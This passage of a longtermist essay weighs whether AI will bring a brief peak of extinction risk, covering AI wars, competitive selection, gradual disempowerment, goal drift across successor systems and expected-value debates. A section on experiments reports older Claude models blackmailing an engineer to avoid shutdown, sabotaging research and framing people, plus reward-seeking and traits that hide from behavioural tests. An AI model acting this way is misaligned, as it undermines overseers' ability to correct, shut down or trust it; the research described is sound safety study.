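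The rising power would gladly promise such a split, but it can't guarantee that it will keep the promise once it is stronger. AI with verifiable goals might solve this problem if the rising power could build the promise into the systems that will run its army. In the meantime, rapid AI progress makes the problem worse, because a lead that would once have taken decades to build could appear within months.

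Most wars would not kill everyone. If a major war between AI-run powers broke out once every thousand years and had a 1% chance of causing extinction, it would add about 0.1% to the risk per century. If the peak risk were 10%, the AI transition would still be about a hundred times as dangerous as a later century. But if such a war came every century and had a 10% chance of causing extinction, the later risk would equal the peak. The actual risk depends on how well defences work against the weapons of the time, and on whether anyone removes the causes of war.

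### Why would the fastest-growing systems spread?

Competition could change the world without any fighting. Bostrom imagines people who copy their minds into computers and then buy specialised programs to do their arithmetic, write their letters and eventually make their personal decisions. Those who insist on doing everything themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, lose ground to the rest. The eventual result might be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play, art and friendship no longer help them compete.

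Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and such pastimes "eudaemonic". Growing even slightly more slowly than other agents would matter over time. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 99% of the world's wealth and increase it by 4% a year, while the others give up everything else for growth and manage 5%. After about 480 years the two groups own equal amounts, and after 960 the eudaemonic agents own only 1%. At growth rates of 40% and 50% a year, the groups would draw level in about 67 years. This can happen without any system wanting to take over, because the systems that grow faster make up more and more of the total.

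In this example the eudaemonic agents' share shrinks, but they still get 4% richer every year, so they need not go extinct. If everyone respects their property, they can live well forever. Bostrom thinks the outcome would still be a disaster, because the others would use up most of space's resources on nothing worthwhile. He also doubts that the peace would last, since a far stronger group might rob the weaker one outright or influence governments to pass laws in its favour.

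Bostrom gives two reasons why enjoyable activities might not survive the way peacocks' tails do, as extravagant displays proving that their owner has resources to spare. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which software may not need, and an audit could prove the same qualities with fewer resources. Some extravagant displays also aren't worth preserving, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

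Error-free copying would not stop this process, because agents could still change as they learned or combined their parts with those of others. The starting population would also include some people happy to give up leisure for growth. Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the kind we value. A country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so he concludes that only a singleton could control the process. He argues only that nobody has good grounds to be confident that competition won't favour worthless agents, not that it will.

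Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the same reasoning to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and traits that affect how widely their owners spread. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ, developers build new ones from successful old ones, and customers adopt some far more than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, predicts that natural selection will favour "selfish" traits, meaning those that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI can behave selfishly without intending to. For example, it might help its developers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder for people to understand.

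However, selection favours whatever the selector rewards. People bred wolves into dogs, and for now people decide which AI systems survive. A company that retires models for harming users is selecting for harmlessness, but this protects people only to the extent that the company can tell what it is selecting. Customers can tell whether an answer is useful but not what goal produced it. And once AI systems choose which other AI systems to build and employ, people may no longer be the selectors.

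### Losing power gradually

People could lose control through many ordinary decisions, each sensible to whoever made it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces this idea of "gradual disempowerment" to a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, who contrasted it with a sudden loss of control. The argument is that governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content. That reason would weaken if machines did all of this more cheaply. A company that kept employing people would lose business to one that did not, and a government that protected human jobs might fall behind a rival state.

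People who lost influence in one area could then lose it in others. Voters might demand laws to protect their incomes, but a state that drew most of its revenue from machines would have less need to please them. If AI systems also produced most news and entertainment, they could influence what voters demanded. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

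Gradual disempowerment would not cause extinction by itself. Machines might bid up the price of land and energy until most people could not afford food, and governments might allow it. But people who had lost their jobs might still own shares in the machines, and a very rich economy could support them at little cost. Extinction is therefore a much less clear danger than a permanent loss of power.

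*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises accounts of this kind, which combine a slow loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. It is doubtful that both could last long. People who saw their influence disappearing might strike, riot or elect governments that shut the data centres, and they would be most able to do so early on. This backlash might save them, but it might also start conflicts between countries that had slowed AI development and those that had not.

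### Would there be only one transition?

A slow process like this has no obvious moment when humanity is past the danger. *Cyborg Periods*, an essay based mostly on the ideas of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, argues that there will probably be several AI transitions, at different times in different areas of life. Each area may pass through three stages. Humans start out far better than AI, then teams of humans and AI beat either alone, and finally humans contribute nothing useful. One comment on the essay suggests that an area has reached the last stage when spending all of a project's $1,000 budget on AI gives a better result than moving even one dollar to human labour. The essay puts chess in this stage, though some readers dispute even that.

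The order of these transitions could matter a great deal. If AI improved human coordination before it automated AI research, countries might agree on limits while they could still enforce them. But if AI became able to shape culture first, an ideology in which handing power to machines is virtuous might spread. The essay suggests that the middle stage may be decisive, because people would by then have powerful tools and could still change course.

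However, several transitions would only make the peak longer, not create a state risk. Suppose that AI transforms five areas and that each change carries a 2% risk of extinction. The total risk is about 10%, and the danger ends with the last change. But if a comparable change happened every ten years forever, the risk would be about 18% in *every* century. *Cyborg Periods* gives reasons to expect a finite series but none to expect an endless one. An endless series would need a source of change that never runs out, most likely AI systems that keep building their own successors.

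### Would goals survive a thousand handovers?

Each time one generation of AI hands its work to the next, the new system might have slightly different goals. If each handover changes the goals with probability *p*, and the changes are independent and permanent, the chance that a line of systems keeps its original goals through *n* handovers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance that a handover fails | Lineages intact after 1,000 handovers | After 10,000 |
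|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% |

If a new generation arrived every month, a thousand handovers would take only 83 years. At a failure rate of 0.1% per handover, a lineage would then have about a 70% chance of losing its original goals within a century. To keep that chance below 0.1% per century, the failure rate would have to be less than one in a million.

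Goals could also change without any single failure. If each handover shifted a goal by a tiny step in a random direction, the steps would partly cancel out, and a thousand of them would typically move the goal about 32 times as far as one step. A thousand steps in the same direction would move it a thousand times as far. A small but consistent pressure is therefore much more dangerous than random errors of the same size, and competition could create such a pressure.

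With many lineages, drift and selection would work together. If each handover had a 0.1% chance of changing a lineage's goals, about 630 out of 1,000 lineages would have changed after 1,000 handovers. Most of the changes might be harmless or handicap the systems that had them. But a few lineages might come to value growth for its own sake, and those would spread and crowd out the rest. A singleton with a single lineage would avoid this competition, but nobody could replace it if its goals failed.

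The calculation could easily be too pessimistic. Systems might stop replacing themselves once they were as good as physics allows, and they could keep a record of the original goals to check against, as error correction requires. Better systems should also be better at building successors. If the failure rate started at 0.1% per handover and halved after every hundred handovers, about 82% of lineages would keep their goals forever.

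### What have experiments found?

Experiments on today's models can at least test whether training gives a system the intended goals and whether it keeps them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Older Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. The Anthropic team gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

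They first used about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations that closely resembled the tests, which cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations that were less like the tests, in which a person, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the tests. In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

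These improvements lasted, which is the most relevant result for repeated handovers. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The versions that had studied the documents kept their advantage. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test of stability because the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward the model for abandoning its principles. The team says its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

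Good behaviour in training also doesn't fully determine a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same final training. The models generalised from the same examples to different values. A developer who copied only the last stage of an older model's training could therefore get a new model that behaved like the old one in familiar situations but differently elsewhere.

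#### Selection inside training

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, and researchers have begun to borrow its mathematics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E[*w*Δ*z*]/*w̄*

Here *z* is the strength of a trait, *w* is how strongly selection favours whatever carries it, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the change due to selection, which is positive if the trait tends to accompany success, whether or not the trait causes that success. The second term covers changes to the trait as it is passed on. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at a task show some trait, that those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5, and that training copies attempts in proportion to their reward. The share of attempts with the trait then rises from 50% to about 54.5% in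 one round.

The experimenters trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked patterns of activity inside it. They held the trait scores fixed so that only selection could change the averages. Whether a pattern initially accompanied correct answers helped predict whether it strengthened or weakened, though the size and course of the change varied between patterns. A trait unrelated to mathematics could therefore spread because it happens to accompany correct answers.

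In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and report that it holds across several models and training set-ups. They want to find and remove the pressures that produce misaligned traits. Researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model tries to score well with whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a habit that works in only one kind of task brings little reward in the others, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the worry to any motive that makes its own selection more likely, but says it is far from certain that such motives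 will arise.

The evidence that models' goals drift during training is mixed so far. Apollo and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training and taught them that the model's grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. So this kind of drift depends on how developers train a model, which suggests they may be able to avoid it.

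#### Ten generations of a love of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output. They trained a small language model to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained anything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote numbers to train the next one, and so on for ten generations, with only the first model seeing any words about owls.

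When Vo and colleagues asked the first model to choose an animal, it mentioned owls every time. The next generation did so in 55.6% of its answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model, without this training, never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first handover, the preference weakened by about 10% per generation. If that pace continued, owls would appear in fewer than 1% of answers within another 30 generations.

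The experiment gives two reasons for concern. An unwanted trait can pass through data in which nobody could see it, and a trait that people wanted to keep would have faded quickly. The experiment also shows that testing behaviour alone can miss a trait that is still present. When the experimenters removed the standard instructions that normally precede a conversation, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the preference.

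The figures come from only three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting models because their data was unusually usable. In another chain, the first model answered mostly in words, so little data passed the filter and the trait disappeared. Real developers would also pass on goals through clear instructions and examples, which should work far better than strings of digits.

#### How far do these results reach?

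These experiments provide hardly any evidence about superintelligence, because in all of them people designed the training and the models had little power to interfere with it. A superintelligence might design its own successors and understand its goals well enough to copy them precisely. It might also hide a goal that it expected its inspectors to remove. Either difference could matter more than anything researchers have measured so far.

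Current tests also can't establish the required reliability. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million handovers fails, people would need about three million independent trials without a failure. Vo and colleagues observed a few dozen handovers. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a perfect score on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in other situations, and describe aligning superintelligent systems as an unsolved problem.

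### Could the systems make peace?

Superintelligent rivals would presumably see these dangers too and have good reason to end them, perhaps by merging. Suppose the two powers from the first example would each prefer a share of the prize to a war. They could jointly build a new system that devotes 60% of the prize to one power's goals and 40% to the other's, then shut themselves down. Neither could later break the agreement, because neither would still exist as a separate agent.

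As with AI-enforced treaties, each side would first have to verify the new system's goals. The terms of the merger would also depend on each side's power. Rivals that expected to merge would therefore want to be as strong as possible beforehand, which could set off a final arms race. People with no power to bargain might get nothing unless some of the systems cared about them. Bostrom sees a little hope here, because coalitions at war would want allies, and some agents with humane values might join the winning side in return for permanent protection. He calls this a costly and risky detour, and it assumes that nobody first uses a weapon that kills everyone.

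Mutual policing would require less trust. Ten powers could agree that if one attacked, the other nine would stop it. This would deter a lone aggressor but not a coalition of six, and it would fail against a weapon that worked before the others could respond. The ten could also police competition by taxing systems that grew too fast. But all ten would have to take part, because any power that refused would outgrow the rest.

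An alliance strong enough to do all this permanently would count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The singleton could be minimal, since he allows that even a widely shared moral code could qualify if it provided for its own enforcement. These replies therefore show how a world of independent, competing systems might become a singleton, not that such a world can stay safe. The peak in extinction risk is short only if that change happens quickly.

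Drift needs a different reply, because most changes in values don't kill anyone. Human values have changed enormously since the Middle Ages, and few people today would want their ancestors to have prevented that. Suppose each monthly handover had a 0.1% chance of changing a system's goals, but only one change in a thousand led to extinction. The system's goals would probably change within a century, but the extinction risk would be only about 0.1% per century.

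People could then be safe from extinction for a very long time, even though the AI transition had not settled what the future would be like. It might also become hard to say whether humanity had died out, because many small changes, each acceptable to the previous generation, could add up to a civilisation that people alive today would not endorse as a successor.

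## How sure must we be that safety will follow?

Nobody can show that rival AI systems will settle into a lasting peace, or that defences will hold against every later technology, so the argument would fail if premise 3 had to be certain. Its defenders reply that the premise needs only a reasonable chance of being true, because nearly all the expected value lies in the worlds that become safe.

### Why a small chance of safety counts for so much

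Take again the project that cuts a 10% transition risk to 9%. The cut is worth 0.1*v* if the later risk stays at 10% per century, and 10,000*v* if the later risk falls to one in a million. Someone whose credence (the probability they assign) is 99% for the first outcome and 1% for the second should therefore value the cut at:

0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 10,000*v* ≈ 100*v*

This person is almost sure that the danger will persist, but values the cut a thousand times as highly as someone who is completely sure. The table gives the value for other credences, assuming the risk otherwise stays at 10%.

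| Credence that risk falls | If it falls to 0.1% per century | If it falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5*v* | 5,000*v* |
| 10% | 1.1*v* | 1,000*v* |
| 1% | 0.2*v* | 100*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.11*v* | 10*v* |
| 0.001% | 0.1*v* | 0.2*v* |

So the reply works only within limits. A 0.001% credence in the deep fall merely doubles the value of the cut, to 0.2*v*, and a 1% credence in a fall in risk to 0.1% does the same.

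Averaging the later risk before putting it into the formula undervalues the cut. In the 99-to-1 example, the average risk is 9.9% per century, which would make the cut worth only about 0.1*v*. The cut is worth more than that because a few very long futures greatly raise the average length of the future while hardly changing the average risk.

Shulman makes the same point about humanity's expected lifespan. At a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would last 100 million years on average. If humanity has only an even chance of becoming that safe, and otherwise goes extinct early, the average is still about 50 million years. The two figures are almost the same on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Shulman thinks the chance is better than even, and replies to Thorstad that the opposing argument works only if we are well over 99% confident that humanity won't become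 safe.

He also cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who found that when several discount rates are plausible, the lowest one dominates in the long run. Extinction risk works like a discount rate, because it lowers the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy a distant benefit. Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* illustrates this with two estimates. The *Stern Review* used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% per year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, compared with almost none at 0.1%. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should put the chance at 18%, the same as from a steady risk of about 0.017% per year, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

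If lasting survival means a risk of one in a million per century, Rendall's 5% or 10% credence in it makes the cut worth 500*v* to 1,000*v*, without relying on a tiny probability. Rendall quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

Thorstad has little quarrel with the arithmetic. *High risk, low reward* deliberately keeps to standard expected utility theory, so that it might persuade people who disagree with its conclusion, and under that theory a small credence counts in full. In the discussion below the forum version of his argument, Thorstad agreed that a credence of one in a million could be enough on many assumptions. (In the example here it would add only 0.01*v*, so the later risk would have to be lower still, or the future much more valuable than the present.)

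### What the simple calculation leaves out

Thorstad's main answer in that discussion is that the form of the hypothesis matters. Suppose that the risk falls to one in a million but returns to 10% for one century in every hundred. Humanity would then last about 1,000 centuries on average, and the cut would be worth about 10*v* instead of 10,000*v*, a loss of 99.9%. Thorstad thinks that, without a story about superintelligence, this pattern is easier to believe than permanently low risk, because people will invent new weapons and have reckless leaders again.

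Thorstad also argues that a critic can combine several objections, even if none of them defeats the whole case alone. Suppose someone initially believes that the best way to help the distant future does 10<sup>15</sup> times as much good as the best way to help people now. If they give the time of perils hypothesis a credence of 1 in 100,000, the advantage shrinks to 10<sup>10</sup>. Doubts about the moral theory might remove another factor of ten, and so might the possibility that the future will be bad. Thorstad suggests that doubts about the time of perils hypothesis alone could reduce the advantage by three to ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

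This is a fair way to argue, but the size of the loss depends on our credence that safety will follow. At 1% the loss is two orders of magnitude, while on Shulman's view it is less than one order of magnitude. Thorstad needs a reason for a very low credence beyond the fact that we are uncertain.

Treating the height of the peak and the later risk as unrelated can also overstate the value of the cut, and this error is easier to overlook. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the peak is 1% and the later risk is one in a million. If it is hard, the peak is 19% and the later risk stays at 10%. The average peak is 10% and there is an even chance of safety, so the simple calculation values the cut at 5,000*v*. The right answer is about 500*v*, because most of the danger that the project removes is in worlds that would remain dangerous anyway. One commenter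 in Thorstad's thread described this error as borrowing the risk reduction from vulnerable worlds and the long future from safe ones.

The opposite link is also possible. A superintelligence that arrived suddenly and had no rivals might be especially dangerous if misaligned and especially good at ending later risks if aligned. The simple calculation would then give too low a figure.

Expected value is also very sensitive to the most optimistic possibilities. Suppose we add a 0.1% credence that the later risk falls to one in 100 million. This adds 1,000*v*, ten times as much as the 1% credence in a fall to one in a million. If humanity can't outlast the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable, the extra credence adds only about 95*v*. Because a one-in-a-thousand possibility can change the result this much, the calculation can show that the cut is worth far more than 0.1*v*, but not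 how much more.

### Should we expect risk to fall after it has risen?

Some of the disagreement is about priors, the probabilities people should assign before they look at specific arguments about AI. Thorstad points out that few quantities in nature rise, soon drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever. He thinks someone who knew nothing else might give the time of perils hypothesis less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion.

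One commenter called a credence of 1 in 100,000 badly miscalibrated and proposed a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if he came to think the hypothesis more likely than not within ten years, and would otherwise receive $1. Another participant asked how anyone could judge calibration on such a question, since a change of mind might reflect cultural shifts rather than better evidence.

One commenter in the thread gave a more substantial reply, that every alternative is surprising too. If the risk had always been as high as pessimists believe it is now, at 20% per century, the chance of humans lasting the 300,000 years that our species has existed would be about 1 in 10<sup>291</sup>. So if the risk is high today, it must have risen from a low level, and it can now either stay high or fall. The commenter saw no strong reason to expect it to stay high, and wanted one before putting the chance of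 a fall below 10%.

Another participant answered that several ordinary patterns do favour continued danger:

- **Rare jumps:** if large changes seldom happen, a risk that has just jumped will probably stay where it is.
- **Oscillation:** if risk rises and falls repeatedly, every quiet period ends, and over a long time the high points decide whether humanity survives.
- **Wandering:** if risk moves at random, it may rise further as easily as it falls.

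Also, a fall in risk supports the AI argument only if it is soon, deep and lasting. The first commenter admitted overlooking the possibility that risk oscillates. On reflection, they thought that priors alone might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false, but not the 99.999% or more that Thorstad seemed to want. Even this large concession leaves a credence of 0.1% to 10% in the hypothesis. If the risk falls to one in a million, the cut is then worth between 10*v* and 1,000*v*.

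The same commenter considered dangers to individuals. Someone who recovers from an infection, or is shot at and missed, soon returns to roughly their usual risk of death. Hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one-in-four chance of dying. But it is also hard to think of a danger that leaves its survivors much *safer* than they were before it.

For humanity, the usual level is the natural risk, which Ord estimates at 1 in 10,000 per century. A return to that level would make the cut worth 100*v*. Shulman's figure of one in a million is a hundred times lower, so humanity would have to become far safer than it was before it had any dangerous technology. Analogies with ordinary dangers give some support to a return to the natural level, but none to Shulman's figure, which has to rest on specific claims about what superintelligence could do.

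One participant doubted that the exercise was worth much, because technology drives the risk and the priors ignore technology. This objection seems right. For example, inventions may run out, and then even a wandering risk would eventually settle, but we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether it would settle high or low.

In another forum exchange, one writer argued that a person can be nearly certain that safety won't come only if they believe either that no achievable way of organising society would make risk very low, or that humanity has almost no chance of reaching such a society. The writer thought the first belief unlikely, partly because error-correcting codes show that people can build very reliable systems from unreliable parts. They thought the second possible, but hard to be confident about.

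The other participant objected that this reasoning is all or nothing, since society might settle at a risk of about 1% per century, much as it lives with nuclear weapons. In that case the cut is worth only 1*v*. This middle outcome deserves a good deal of credence, but it doesn't give us a reason to put the chance of something much safer at one in a million.

### Eighteen things that may have to be true

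Bernard tests the AI version of the hypothesis by listing 18 premises it may require. Six concern the danger now, including Carlsmith's claims about power-seeking AI, and five are the conditions for aligned AI to make the world lastingly safe. Five more describe a large and good future: aligned AI creates a great deal of value, human lives go well, animals' lives are not too bad, digital minds matter and don't fare too badly, and humanity meets no aliens. The last two are the ethical premises that the value of separate lives adds up and that future lives don't count for much less than present ones.

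If the premises are independent and each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true is 0.75<sup>18</sup>, or 0.56%. At 50% each, it is about four in a million. Each premise would need a probability of about 96% for there to be an even chance that all 18 are true. Bernard offers these products only as illustrations and doesn't defend any particular credence for the premises. He does think a low credence in the whole is reasonable.

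The premises are clearly not independent. Bernard notes that an AI able to solve other existential risks would also be more likely to stop hostile AI. Suppose there is an even chance that people will learn to check an AI's goals reliably, and that each of the five safety conditions has a 95% chance of holding if they do and a 55% chance if they don't. Each condition then has a 75% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 41%, compared with 24% if they were independent.

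However, correlation between premises doesn't always help the argument, because some premises make others less likely. One of the first six is that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. The greater the difference in difficulty, the greater the danger now, but the less likely it is that an aligned AI would stay aligned for millions of years.

Bernard also acknowledges that the calculation could be accused of the "multiple stage fallacy". Almost any claim looks improbable if someone splits it into enough steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies, especially if they forget that each step is more likely once the earlier ones have happened. The argument may not need all 18 steps either. A reader pointed out that it would work even if AI were the only serious danger, and Bernard agreed. Safety could also be achieved without AI. And the conclusion can survive if some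 premises are false. For example, a vast future would still be immensely valuable if every future life counted for only 1% as much as a present one.

When another reader asked which premises mattered most, Bernard said that the argument needs only four claims: risk is high now, it will be much lower later, the future will be long and good, and morality gives that future great weight. If each claim is 75% likely, and we again assume independence, the chance that all four are true is 32%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Bernard was least sure that risk will be much lower later, and he thought the least plausible of the 18 premises was that there are no unforeseen dangers.

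Merging the premises doesn't make the argument any stronger. If the claim that risk will fall requires all five safety conditions, giving it 75% means giving each condition about 94% on average, assuming they are independent. Bernard's long list is a useful check on anyone who finds the short one easy to accept. But the figure of four in a million assumes that all 18 claims must be true and that each has an independent 50% chance, even though the claims are related. A credence of around a few percent is much easier to defend, and in the example above it would make the cut worth hundreds of centuries.

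### Small chances and minute ones

Some people are still uneasy with a credence of 1%, because the calculation then depends on an outcome that probably won't happen. Bernard warns that anyone who justifies work on existential risk solely by this version of the hypothesis must be comfortable relying on probabilities below 1%. They might even have to accept a "fanatical" decision theory, which ranks a tiny chance of a vast enough benefit above any ordinary benefit.

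The standard example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic to give you an enormous amount of happiness in return. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promise makes the expected value of handing it over positive. Some philosophers therefore propose ignoring tiny probabilities. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Petra Kosonen argues that people who do this should still prioritize the long-term future.

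Refusing every such gamble has a downside too. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes an argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which someone starts with a guaranteed reward and is repeatedly offered a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely. Refusing any single trade seems timid, but if each trade multiplies the chance of getting the reward by 0.99, about 2,060 trades reduce it to one in a billion. The post suggests applying the rule about tiny probabilities to small *changes* in probability as well.

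Whether a risk falls below a fixed cut-off also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A later extinction risk of one in a million per century might look small enough to ignore in each century, but over a million centuries it adds up to a 63% chance of extinction. Rounding it down to zero every century would mean treating humanity as certain to survive.

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh said economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale, especially when the probabilities are uncertain. He still warned against giving up cost–benefit analysis, because it offers a disciplined way to think about how much extinction would destroy.

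In the first example, the project adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving the transition, and there is a 1% chance that survival leads to lasting safety. The project therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of securing a very long future that humanity would otherwise have lost. That chance is small but not unusually so, since people wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a serious crash is much lower.

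A single donor's chance of making the difference can be far smaller. In Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a $1 million grant buys about two trillionths of humanity's labour over the next thousand years. If all that labour together could raise the chance of surviving those years by one percentage point, the grant raises it by 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>. Tarsney calls this estimate very conservative. Even so, if we give a one-in-a-million chance to a future that combines settlement of the stars with very low later risk, the grant is about 47 times as valuable as the same sum spent on public health. But that result depends on the product of the two probabilities, a chance of about 2 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Tarsney concludes that the case is robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, and may otherwise depend on a tolerance for fanaticism.

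Tarsney also cites a much more optimistic estimate by Benjamin Todd, on which $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A grant of $1 million would then have a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference. If 100,000 people with $1 million each to give all ignored a chance that small, none would give, and together they would miss the whole one-point reduction in risk. Anyone proposing a rule for ignoring small chances therefore has to specify whether it applies to each person's contribution or to what everyone achieves together.

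Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a principled way to decide how small a chance of a vast gain is worth taking. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing a dominated option is hard to justify, even for someone who dislikes gambling. Suppose a person can secure one unit of benefit for certain, but their uncertainty about how much value the universe contains apart from their actions spans about a billion units. Taking the certain benefit raises the chance that the total passes any given level by only about one in a billion. A gamble whose chance of a vast gain is somewhat higher than one in a billion can raise it by more. If extreme totals are already likely enough, the gamble is better at every level and so dominates.

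On this view, a cautious person may have to act on chances of around 10<sup>-9</sup> but may ignore a chance of 10<sup>-30</sup>. With a 1% credence in lasting safety, Todd's figure gives the grant a chance of 10<sup>-9</sup>, at the threshold, while Tarsney's conservative figure gives 2 × 10<sup>-16</sup>, far below it. Tarsney judges that even people who reject fanaticism are probably required to put existential risk first when expected value favours it. He adds that the case is borderline and that other reasonable probability estimates might reverse the conclusion.

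## Does a peak of risk make this century pivotal, or only dangerous?

A strong case for reducing extinction risk now would not show that this century is a hinge of history. Danger is the chance that things go badly, which is different from how much influence people have over the outcome. If a nearby star were going to sterilise the Earth in 2090 and no defence were possible, this would be the most dangerous century in human history, but nobody living in it could influence whether humanity survived.

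### What counts as influence

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. On this definition, a century is the hinge of history only if a dollar or an hour of work does far more good in it than in other centuries. High risk makes a century more influential only if money or work can reduce the risk. Influence also varies between people living at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic doesn't have access to the opportunities that might make this century influential for a rich donor.

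The definition leaves out investment because MacAskill wants it to guide the choice between giving now and giving later. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries loses almost none of the future, so altruists have a reason to save unless the present offers opportunities that later times won't. MacAskill doubted that the present offers such opportunities, partly because a random member of a population of trillions would almost certainly not be among its most influential people. By 2025 he had largely changed his view. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that close study of trends such as AI progress had predicted events better than broad base rates.

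The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast future population, since it places us among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. Anyone who knew this would know that humanity will survive, and would see no urgency in preventing extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, because his hinge is a time when survival is in doubt.

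Mogensen suggests that the claim could refer to the *expected* number of future people, which can be astronomical even if humanity may soon die out. The argument from random membership is then much weaker. For a future of a trillion trillion people, MacAskill put the prior chance of being among the million most influential at one in a million trillion. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last. If it is, the million are drawn from about eight billion people, so the overall chance of being one of them is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

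However, nearly all of that probability comes from worlds where humanity dies out soon. In those worlds, we would be among the most influential of all present and future people mainly because hardly anyone would come after us. Mogensen's reply shows that a low prior can't rule out a hinge of Parfit's kind, but we still need a reason to think that people can affect which world they are in.

MacAskill's second argument for waiting was that knowledge grows. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches and could not have known about most risks to humanity's survival, let alone reduced them. People today know much more about these risks and how to reduce them, and their successors should know more still. Mogensen replies that the choice depends on the difference between how much good a dollar does when spent directly and when invested. If both do ten times as much good as they did a century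 ago, the trend gives no reason to prefer either.

Mogensen also finds the boundary between investment and direct spending unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting new altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. If investment means giving up an immediate benefit for a distant one, almost everything people do for the long-run future is investment.

In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) tested six existing definitions, proposed a seventh, and found that none met all their criteria. They recommend dropping the idea and concentrating on specific risks and decisions, since strong action against today's dangers doesn't require the present to be unique. That seems right about action, but premise 5 compares this century with others, so defending it requires some measure of how pivotal a century is. MacAskill's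 is good enough to show where the difficulty lies.

### Is the risk cheaper to remove, or is there only more of it?

Suppose that the AI transition carries a 10% risk and that every later century carries 0.1%. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is then worth *v*, one century like ours, to the people alive at the time, whether they live during the transition or long after it. (Seen from today, the later cut is worth a tenth less, because humanity may not get that far.)

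The transition matters more because it contains a hundred times as much risk to remove, but its influence in MacAskill's sense also depends on how many resources it takes to reduce that risk.

| Cost of reducing risk | Good done per dollar in the transition, compared with later |
|---|---|
| Halving the risk costs the same in both periods | 100 times as much |
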